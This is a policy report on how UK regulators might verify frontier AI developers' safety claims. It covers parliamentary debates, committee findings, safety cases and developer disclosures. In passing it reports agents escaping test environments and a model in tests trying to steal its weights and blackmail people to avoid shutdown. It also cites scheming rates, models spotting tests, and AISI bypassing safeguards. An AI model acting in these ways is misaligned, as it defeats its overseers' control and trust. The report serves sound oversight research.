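# Verifying what AI developers claim: evidence, methods and institutions for regulators

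## The problem, and the questions raised in Parliament

Verification means establishing whether a claim is true using evidence beyond the claimant's word. In AI regulation, the claimants are developers, the companies that train AI models, and the most important claims concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer may say that its model gives no real help to someone making a biological weapon, or that its safeguards stop most attempts at misuse. Governments increasingly want to act on such claims but mostly cannot check them. The UK has a public body that tests frontier models, but only with the companies' consent, and both Houses of Parliament raised this arrangement repeatedly in 2026.

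### Why a developer's word is not enough

Lord Booth-Smith, who heads policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the AI developer Anthropic, told MPs in October 2026 that "we think they are safe", referring to the models his company had deployed, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He may be sincere and correct, but a regulator would have difficulty checking the claim independently. The company holds the model, the test results and the record of whatever went wrong during training, and the regulator sees what the company chooses to hand over. The company also gains when a model is judged safe to release, because it earns money from the model only if it releases it.

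Developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that the companies apply different thresholds for what counts as safe and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The same model could therefore pass at one company and fail at another, even if both companies were honest. To judge whether a model is safe enough, a regulator would need both the test results and a threshold to compare them with.

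Tom Duff Gordon, a vice-president at OpenAI, told the same hearing that his company had scrapped the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend). He offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It is some evidence, because giving up a release is a sacrifice and so more convincing than a statement alone. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose the pass mark and decided what to disclose. An outsider cannot tell from one cancelled release how many earlier models passed tests that were too easy. OpenAI seems to accept the general case for outside checks. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports the company's argument that independent verification would be better than leaving frontier companies largely to decide their own safety rules, and adds that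 rich companies can absorb the cost of such checks more easily than their smaller rivals.

### Verification, evaluation, audit and certification

People use these words loosely, and a regulator faced with the claim "safe to release" would get something different from each.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model does or can do. An evaluator might ask a new model for help with a nerve agent, phrasing the request in several hundred ways, and count the answers that would help a poisoner. The count is evidence of how the model responds to those prompts. It does not show whether the developer will release the version it supplied for the test, or whether the count is low enough.

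An *audit* is a structured check of a company's systems, records or conduct against stated criteria. An auditor of the same release would ask whether the developer ran the tests its own safety policy requires, who signed off the results and whether anyone overruled them. The auditor takes the criteria as given, so a company with a poor policy can pass if its records are in order.

*Certification* is a formal decision that something meets a standard, often a condition of sale or use. It requires a written standard and a body entitled to refuse certification. Australia's experience suggests that governments find this difficult. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim* recounts how the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in 2024, nine of them identical to those in an existing voluntary standard. The tenth would have required conformity assessment,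 the system of audits and certificates already used for technology and security products. In December 2025 the government confirmed that it would not proceed with the mandatory guardrails.

Verification starts with a claim specific enough for evidence to refute. "Safe to release" is too vague, so a verifier would first have to get a more precise claim from the developer, for instance that, with the safeguards customers will have, the model gives useful help with a nerve agent in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. The verifier might then use an evaluation, an audit or both, and would find that the claim is true, that it is false or that the evidence does not settle it. The finding would not by itself permit release, because a regulator could verify the claim and still refuse to certify the model if it judged one in a thousand to be too many.

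Engineers use the word "verification" more narrowly. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, treats it as assessing whether a system works as specified. Regulators need to know whether what a company has said is true, and a model can meet a lax specification while the company's public statement about it is false.

Verification also does little on its own. RAND, an American research organisation, examined how sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care get companies to follow security standards, and identified four foundations: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, compliance verification and enforcement. A verifier needs requirements to check companies against, and a failed check changes nothing unless those requirements are enforced. The British debate in 2026 was often about the other three foundations, even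 when speakers talked about testing.

### Two debates in the Lords

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. The government has not introduced such legislation, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). It has relied instead on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release. An earlier government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When an MP asked in October 2025 about the effect of making such tests compulsory, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that AISI works "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

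Ministers gave the same figure in January and June 2026. The number is respectable, but it counts only the models that companies let AISI test and does not show how many others there were, if any.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first Lords debate, on 8 January, after the head of MI5 had warned of AI systems that might evade human control. Many speakers focused on superintelligence, which Lord Fairfax wanted Britain to prohibit, but several discussed who can see inside AI systems and who may judge them (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Kidron spoke of infrastructure that the state "can neither inspect nor exit". Baroness Cass cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying it would be a failure if companies alone made every judgement about how to build the technology. Baroness Harding observed that AISI's scientific work examines what models do now, but that somebody also has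 to decide what they should do. Her remark is perhaps the most useful in the debate for a regulator, because laboratory tests can measure how often a model misbehaves but cannot determine what rate is acceptable.

Lord Leong said for the government that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, through the laws and regulators that already cover organisations such as hospitals, employers and lenders. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers a free pass. Lord Leong replied that the level at which to regulate was still under discussion, and later that it would be difficult to cover everything in one bill. The choice of level matters a good deal for verification because a regulator at the point of use deals with the bank or hospital that bought the model, and the buyer has no more access to the developer's test results than the regulator has.

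In the second debate, on 4 June, peers discussed Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. Lord Tarassenko told the House that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. Speakers drew opposite lessons from the episode (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Watson said that the developer had held back on this occasion but a more profit-driven company might not, and that the country could not rely on private companies to do the right thing. Lord Young of Acton, speaking later, said the episode proved that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first, and he feared that new rules would favour incumbents with compliance departments. Lord Tarassenko worried that a future prime minister could repurpose or close AISI overnight, because no statute protects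 it.

Lord Young has a point about incentives, but he took it too far. An incentive to test is a reason to expect that tests happen, but it doesn't let outsiders know what the tests found. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, gave better evidence for the voluntary system when she said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards in response to AISI's findings. Yet in a Lords exchange later that month, partly reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch, that some of these could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. If that account is right, AISI and Anthropic interpreted the same findings differently, and only Anthropic's interpretation affected the release.

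### The companies and the officials before MPs

Pressure for legislation grew over the summer, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments. In early August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, said that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release, and that AISI has no statutory power at all. A lack of powers may not be the only problem, since several regulators had told the same committee that their greatest hurdle was a lack of resources, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to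 protect human rights in the UK*.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, took the matter further than any other Commons committee. On 7 September it wrote that a request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026, the shorter name on its letterhead). Later that month it summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and told them that the core issue it had uncovered was trust, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

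At the hearing on 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, about the safety concerns that led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence directly to the four companies, and AISI and senior officials appeared last. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) sets out this order and announces a longer inquiry.

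The companies took different positions on mandatory rules. According to the news site Infobae, Lord Booth-Smith said for Anthropic that rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon was more guarded, saying that some elements should be mandatory, beginning with incident reporting, and that relying on voluntary commitments was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. When a member asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind directly whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, he answered that the company's priority was work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed the fact that Britain already had sectoral regulators and was not starting from nothing. This was consistent with his evidence to the Joint Committee in February, when, Computer Weekly reported, he called the UK's approach thoughtful and sensible.

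In these answers, Larter and Sherman declined to endorse legislation but did not reject it outright. The other two endorsed different things. OpenAI would begin with a duty to report incidents. A regulator would learn from those reports what has already gone wrong, but the duty would not by itself let anyone test a claim made before release.

OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to respond to warnings or evidence that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said that if AISI or one of the intelligence agencies raised the alarm about a model, OpenAI would investigate immediately and could halt training or deployment. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model on convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Both added that they do not always control a model that runs on another company's infrastructure, according to *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* by the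 Polish broadcaster TVN24. Anthropic's promise is also limited because the company itself decides whether the evidence is convincing.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, then acknowledged that the institute cannot stop a company from publishing a model it considers dangerous. He said AISI does not certify models or give them a yes or a no. Members asked Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, whether the whole regime was voluntary, and she said that for the moment it was. Infobae reports both answers. In the terms set out above, AISI evaluates models and can sometimes verify a particular claim, when a developer supplies enough to do so, but its findings do not oblige anyone to act.

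### Ten gaps and four principles

Five weeks later, on 18 November, the committee reported. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety:

1. no definitions of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds;
2. no statutory powers to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and a company's internal use of a model before release;
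5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone may download and copy;
9. inadequate rules on liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

A law could close either the second or the third gap without closing the other. A power of access would let an evaluator examine the model, but it would not specify what the evaluator should establish or oblige the developer to state a claim precise enough to check. A duty to have claims verified would achieve little if the verifier could see only documents that the developer had written. According to the committee's summary, as long as developers cooperate by choice, AISI may not see a new model before its release, may never hear of an incident, and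 cannot count on anyone acting when it and the company disagree about safety. The committee would fill the gaps with legislation and a regulator separate from AISI.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the subject on 30 November with the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees. He read from a letter in which AISI warned, while stating considerable uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He then offered four principles to start an international conversation during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The first is control at every level, so that people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. The second is transparency, under which developers share what they know about risks and report incidents rapidly. The third is independent verification, and the fourth is "AI for good",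 which includes keeping powerful models out of the hands of bad actors. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

As the Prime Minister put it, the third principle would let independent experts, perhaps "embedded within the AI labs", check how effectively developers manage the risks. This is broader than verification in the strict sense. It is closer to an audit, because the experts would need a standard for judging effectiveness before they could begin. The written version, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, includes the independent experts but does not mention embedding them. It says that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, asks the companies to be transparent, and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Access therefore remains as voluntary as it was in October.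 Byrne had pressed this point at the session, asking whether the companies would go along with the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence.

### What Parliament left open

By the end of November, few people in the British discussion were arguing that the developer's word was enough, and even the companies that declined to endorse a law did not argue against being checked. The disagreement was now about what a check would involve. According to SCL, the committee holds that everyone concerned, from the companies to Parliament, should be able to find out who decides the limits, on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who steps in when a company breaches them. That gives four questions to ask when a developer says its new model is safe to release.

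What must the developer show? Until someone outside the company has said which harms count and how much risk is tolerable, "safe" means whatever the company decides. What evidence could the developer use, given that documents, tests, inspection, technical proofs and staff testimony each reveal some things and miss others? Should it show this evidence to a public institute such as AISI, a regulator, or a private assessor whom it pays? And who acts on the answer, particularly when the verifier and the developer disagree about the same results?

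## What a regulator would need to have established

A developer that calls its new model safe to release is making several claims, some about the model or the protections around it and others about the company. A regulator has to separate these claims, because each can be false in a different way and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

### Five kinds of claim

*Capability claims* concern what a model can do. Suppose a developer says that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. One successful break-in under fair conditions would disprove this, but the model might fail a hundred times only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Developers accept in principle that weak testing can hide a capability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, compared companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier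 AI Safety Policies* and found that they include evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. A regulator would therefore need to know how hard the testers tried as well as what they found.

*Safeguard claims* concern how well a model is protected against misuse by its training to refuse and by the filters that screen requests and answers. The claim "Our safeguards block requests for help with weapons" may be true for a casual user but false for a skilled attacker who has a month to work, so nobody can check it until the developer says what kind of attacker it covers, how long they have and what access they get. A developer that lets people download the weights has a harder claim to defend, since anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the filters.

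*Build claims* concern the data, training compute and methods the developer used to make the model. Because they are about the past, they have a definite answer, which is often in the company's logs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training, so that the model does not learn to evade people who monitor that reasoning. A developer's claim to follow this rule would be false if even one training exercise had shown the reasoning to a grader. Claims about training compute are less definite, because someone has to decide whether abandoned runs count.

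*Conduct claims* concern a company's security, its internal use of models and whether it keeps to its own policy. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company monitors frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools". A single unmonitored internal deployment that used tools would refute the part about tools. "Most" is harder to check because it could mean 51% of settings or 99%. Claims to have kept to a policy depend on what the policy covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets round oversight. A company with such a policy could truthfully say that it had complied while doing something risky with an internal model the policy doesn't cover.

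In a *completeness claim*, a developer asserts that it has left out no model, test result or incident. These claims are the hardest to verify because the developer is claiming that something does not exist. It can support any other claim by producing evidence, such as a test result or a signed approval, but no document could confirm that nothing was left out, although one leaked email could refute it. Forty incident reports, for example, do not rule out a forty-first incident.

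A verifier can replace the open-ended claim with a bounded one by checking the developer's list against a total from another source. If the disclosed training runs account for nearly all the computing the company paid for, little is left for a large secret run. Good records also help. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of what its agents do in write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them later. This protects whatever the company recorded, but if nobody recorded an agent's activity, the records would show no visible gap.

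Completeness also affects the other claims. If a developer ran twenty biology tests and published only the five that went well, every published figure could be correct and the regulator would still misjudge the model.

### A claim about biological weapons, taken apart

Even a biologist could not start verifying the claim "this model does not materially help a novice to make a biological weapon" until someone had settled what several of its words mean.

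The harm needs a definition. A biological weapon might be a toxin that kills one person or a pathogen that starts a pandemic, and "make" might or might not include obtaining the ingredients and releasing the result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how AI researchers have defined such harms. One influential framework counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while another includes a model's ability to help create weapons. A model that helped someone kill fifty people with a toxin could pass under the narrower definition. According to the paper, anyone who wants a regulator to evaluate safety arguments has to say who decides which hazards to include.

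"Materially" needs a threshold and a baseline. Suppose that 4 novices in 100 could complete the work with a search engine and 7 in 100 could do so with the model. The developer may say that the model adds three percentage points, and a critic may say that it raises the success rate by 75%, and both would be right. The choice of baseline matters more over time. If the limit is five points above the best model already on sale, and each new model adds three, every model passes, even though 19 novices in 100 would succeed after five releases.

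The next step is to test the model's capability. The most direct way would be an experiment in which two groups of novices spend some weeks in a laboratory, one with the model and one without. Having them make the weapon would be irresponsible, so they would do harmless tasks that require similar skills. The result would be informative only to the extent that those tasks resemble the real work, and with few participants, a difference between the groups could be due to chance. The testers would also need a version of the model that does not refuse, or they might mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

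If the model does help novices, the developer has to rely on its safeguards. Feakins and colleagues sketch the reasoning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The model learns dangerous knowledge from training data that are too vast for the developer to filter completely. Training the model on human feedback reduces harmful answers but doesn't eliminate them. The developer then adds another layer, perhaps training the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and somebody decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A test of these layers should use expert attackers even though the claim is about novices, because a novice can copy a method that an expert has published.

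A verifier also has to establish that the company released the same model that evaluators tested. The company might train the model further after the test, or loosen a filter that was frustrating legitimate biologists. Cryptographic methods can tie a test result to a particular set of weights, but this doesn't show that the product's filters and the company's instructions to the model are also the same.

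Finally, a claim that was true at release can become false if the developer updates the model or connects it to new tools, or if someone outside the company finds a way round its refusals. The Commons committee wants material changes in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger reassessment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

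After all this, a checkable version of the claim might read:

> A person with no laboratory training who uses the released product, along with any public method of evading its safeguards, is at most two percentage points more likely to complete a stated set of tasks within eight weeks than a similar person with a search engine. This claim applies only until the developer next changes the model or its filters.

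This version is much less reassuring than the original, but evidence could show that it is false. Whether the difference is two points or six, which model was tested and whether a public method of evasion exists are questions of fact. Whether the tasks resemble weapon-making closely enough is a scientific judgement, on which biologists may disagree. Whether two points is tolerable and whether a search engine is the right comparison are judgements about acceptable risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the committee's plan, ministers would set the limits, AISI would supply technical evidence and a regulator would enforce the resulting requirements.

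That division seems right, though it will blur in practice because whoever designs the tasks also influences how many models fail. A 2026 American executive order merges the roles altogether by giving the director of the National Security Agency authority both to set the standards that single out the most cyber-capable models and to decide which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch mistakes. The temptation for British ministers is instead to avoid publishing a tolerable number at all.

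### Safety cases

To defend the rewritten claim, the developer would have to combine a laboratory experiment, attacks on the safeguards, version records and a monitoring plan into one argument. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues report that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. AISI made safety cases for AI a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyber-attacks.

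A safety case has a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough to release". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so the main claim already includes the political judgement about which risks are acceptable. Narrower claims support it. In this example, they are that the model gives novices little help even without safeguards, and that the safeguards block most of that help. These claims rest on evidence, such as the difference between the two groups in the laboratory. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. Here, it would be that the tasks need the same skills as building the weapon and that the volunteers resemble the people who might try to build one, so a small difference in the laboratory implies a small difference in the world.

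People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues find this omission in AISI's cyber template, which puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyber-attack.

An assessor's job is to look for reasons the argument might fail, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters found in a case adapted from Google DeepMind's. In one, two claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability rest on the same indirect test. If each claim had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. When both depend on one test, that chance could be as high as 10%, because a bad test would undermine both.

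Another entry is that employees who keep working with AI agents may change their behaviour unpredictably. The paper rates this doubt as serious and says that no further evidence or argument could resolve it. It does not treat an open defeater as proof that a case will fail, since the defeater may only mark where more work is needed. Many of the listed doubts would be fatal to a case that relied only on the model's inability to do harm, but the paper's case also relies on controls that should contain the model if it proves capable of harm. A regulator reading such a table would want to know which doubts the developer had answered, which it had accepted without resolving, and who had decided to accept them.

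### OpenAI's proposal

A safety case written just before release comes too late for some risks, as the escapes from test environments in 2026 showed. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI hopes this documentation will one day amount to full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

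*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜淑情 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another staff member then looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If a newly discovered flaw might invalidate it, the company starts a plan for pausing every affected run.

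This is better than a checklist. The dissent report gives someone the job of finding defeaters, which a team under pressure to finish a run would not otherwise look for. But the person who writes it works for OpenAI, and so does everyone with a veto. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model. By 18 November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, and that its own advisory group "may" review its decisions under the oversight of a committee of its foundation's board. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. Both judgments seem fair. The auditors' access matters most to a regulator, because it could let someone outside the company read the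 dissent and the reply to it.

### When a good argument hides a weak premise

Critics of safety cases worry that a tidy structure makes a poor argument look sound. The developer decides which claims go into the diagram, and an assessor may never think to question a premise that is missing from it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They also report the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

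One result that Feakins and his co-authors cite shows how this could happen. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation company, reported that a training method had cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could accurately report that figure in a safety case. The case would then depend on models behaving in the test as they do elsewhere, which developers have reason to doubt. Under OpenAI's own guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested. If the treated model has become better at spotting tests, scheming might have fallen less than reported, and nothing in the diagram would reveal it.

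Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety results from doing safety cases badly. They think a team should build the case from the start of development and keep revising it until the system is retired, so that it records the decisions that made the system safer. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of careful choices throughout their design, not because test flights didn't crash. The comparison helps less with AI than they suggest. An engine's designers choose how it works, whereas an AI developer trains a model and then has to find out what it has made, so a safety case for AI has to rely more on tests.

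A better reply to Greenblatt is that interpreting evidence also requires premises. Someone who looks at the fall to 1% without a safety case still has to assume that the test measured scheming, and is less likely to notice the assumption. Writing the argument down makes it easier for an assessor to challenge. This works only if the assessor can add missing premises, can obtain the underlying data and does not depend on the developer's goodwill. Otherwise the critics are right, and a regulator would do better with raw test results than with a persuasive document.

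### Two errors, and how much proof to ask for

If a verifier passes a false claim about biological weapons, people may die. If it rejects a true one, the developer loses sales, and patients or researchers may wait longer for a useful tool. A developer that sets its own standard of proof has a reason to set it low, because it suffers much of the harm from a wrong rejection while the public suffers most of the harm from a wrong pass. A regulator may set the standard high, because people will blame it for a disaster but few will notice a missed benefit.

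A little arithmetic shows how the standard should move with the harm. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the claim is true. Let *L* be the loss from passing a false claim and *B* the benefit forgone by rejecting a true one. Passing the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. Passing is the better choice when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

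If the two errors are equally bad, the claim need only be more likely true than false. If a wrong pass is nine times as bad as the other error, the verifier should be 90% sure, and if it is 999 times as bad, 99.9% sure. Nobody will have exact figures for *L* and *B*, and weighing them is again partly political. But the formula implies that different claims need different standards of proof. A claim about training compute that only determines which forms a company fills in might need only to be more likely true than false. That standard would be reckless for the biological claim, and more so if anyone can download the model, because nobody can then recall it.

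Other industries have built this idea into their rules. Feakins and colleagues describe safety integrity levels, under which engineers assess the risk and then work out how much a protective system must reduce it. They suggest that the levels AI developers define for themselves may be comparable, though the engineering levels are usually based on industry standards and the AI levels on voluntary commitments.

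If a wrong pass could end humanity, *L* has no obvious limit, the required probability approaches 1 and no model could pass. Feakins and his co-authors see the same difficulty and turn to a principle from British safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A regulator could check this by asking which further safeguards the company considered and why it rejected them. But a company might do everything practicable and still leave a risk that nobody should accept, so ministers would also need to set a maximum acceptable risk.

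The evidence will often be inconclusive, and the result will then depend on who has the burden of proof. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee would require developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their claims, which puts that burden on the company. If a verifier demands more certainty from the same evidence, it will accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones. For example, a regulator that required 99.9% certainty but could see only the company's own documents would in effect be banning the model. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error.

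### Evidence for each kind of claim

The kinds of evidence open to a regulator differ in what they can add to each kind of claim.

| Claim | Documents | Tests | Inspection | Cryptographic proof | Traces from hardware | Staff reports and incident records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which tests the company ran, and how | Main evidence; finding an ability proves more than missing one | Unpublished results; the model's internal activity | Whether the tested and released models match | Little | Abilities that appeared in use but not in tests |
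| Safeguards | Design and known weaknesses | Attempts to get round them | Whether they are switched on | Which version was running | Little | Misuse that got through |
| Build | Data and training records | Hints only | Code, logs and interviews | Whether records have changed since; perhaps some training steps | Rough scale of training | Shortcuts that staff saw |
| Conduct | Policies and approvals | Trial attacks on the company's security | Main evidence | Whether records have changed since | Rough scale of internal use | Breaches and overruled objections |
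| Completeness | A list to check | Little | Items missing from the list | Later deletions or swaps, but not what nobody recorded | Computing that the list does not explain | One omission is enough to refute the claim |

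## Documents written by the developer

A regulator can start checking whether a model is safe to release most quickly by reading what the developer has written about it. The largest developers publish hundreds of pages a year on what their models can do and how they manage the dangers, and California and the European Union now require some of these documents. Because developers write these documents themselves, the documents alone cannot verify their claims, but they give regulators specific claims to check and occasionally contain admissions.

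### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A *safety framework* sets out in advance which abilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other developers followed. Each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them and can rewrite its policy.

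Developers publish a *system card* or *model card* with a model to describe their tests of it. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) discusses two from early 2025. Anthropic's 123-page card for Claude Opus 4 described the model trying, in tests, to steal its own weights and to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Google wrote in its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed the company's early-warning threshold for help with cyber-attacks. Both companies published these cards voluntarily, and no one was required to check them. A regulator can give unfavourable findings like these more weight than reassuring ones, because a company has less reason to invent bad news about its own product, although reporting a dangerous ability can also advertise how capable the model is.

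A *risk report* covers a company's models together, including some it has not released. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and used the 186-page August edition to disclose a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. That edition, *Risk Report* (2026), is close to a safety case. It argues through eight numbered claims that the risk from misalignment is low, and lists ways the argument could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also printed Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

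A developer that writes its own risk report also decides which risks to include. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of its core threat models, although he understood the argument that these risks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test models against them, protect model weights and manage the risks of using models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, these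 developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The law does not require anyone to check whether the summaries are accurate.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories to that chapter write a framework and then a report on each model for the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission. In each report, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. Signatories are also expected to bring in independent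 evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

A legal duty to publish a framework can also lead a company to write one that promises less. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic was the first company to put a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with nothing binding on internal deployment. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal use but lets the company decide how much to promise. Because the company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises modest.

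### Studies that score the documents

The best-known attempt to measure what developers disclose is an annual index run from Stanford. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their flagship models, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The average score was 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last (AICatNews, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

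*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives an average score of 37 for ten developers in October 2023 and describes a follow-up with 14 developers six months later. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) puts the previous average at 58 and overstates the drop to 40 by calling it a collapse. The 18-point fall reflects changes in the index as well as in the companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index team had added indicators and made several existing ones harder. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them came last. The researchers do conclude that transparency has declined since 2024. The models they scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, came out before SB 53 took effect.

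The index also gives credit for disclosure, whether or not the information is true. One indicator in the original version was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid for data work. A company could have earned the point by publishing a wrong figure, but not by paying well and keeping the figure private.

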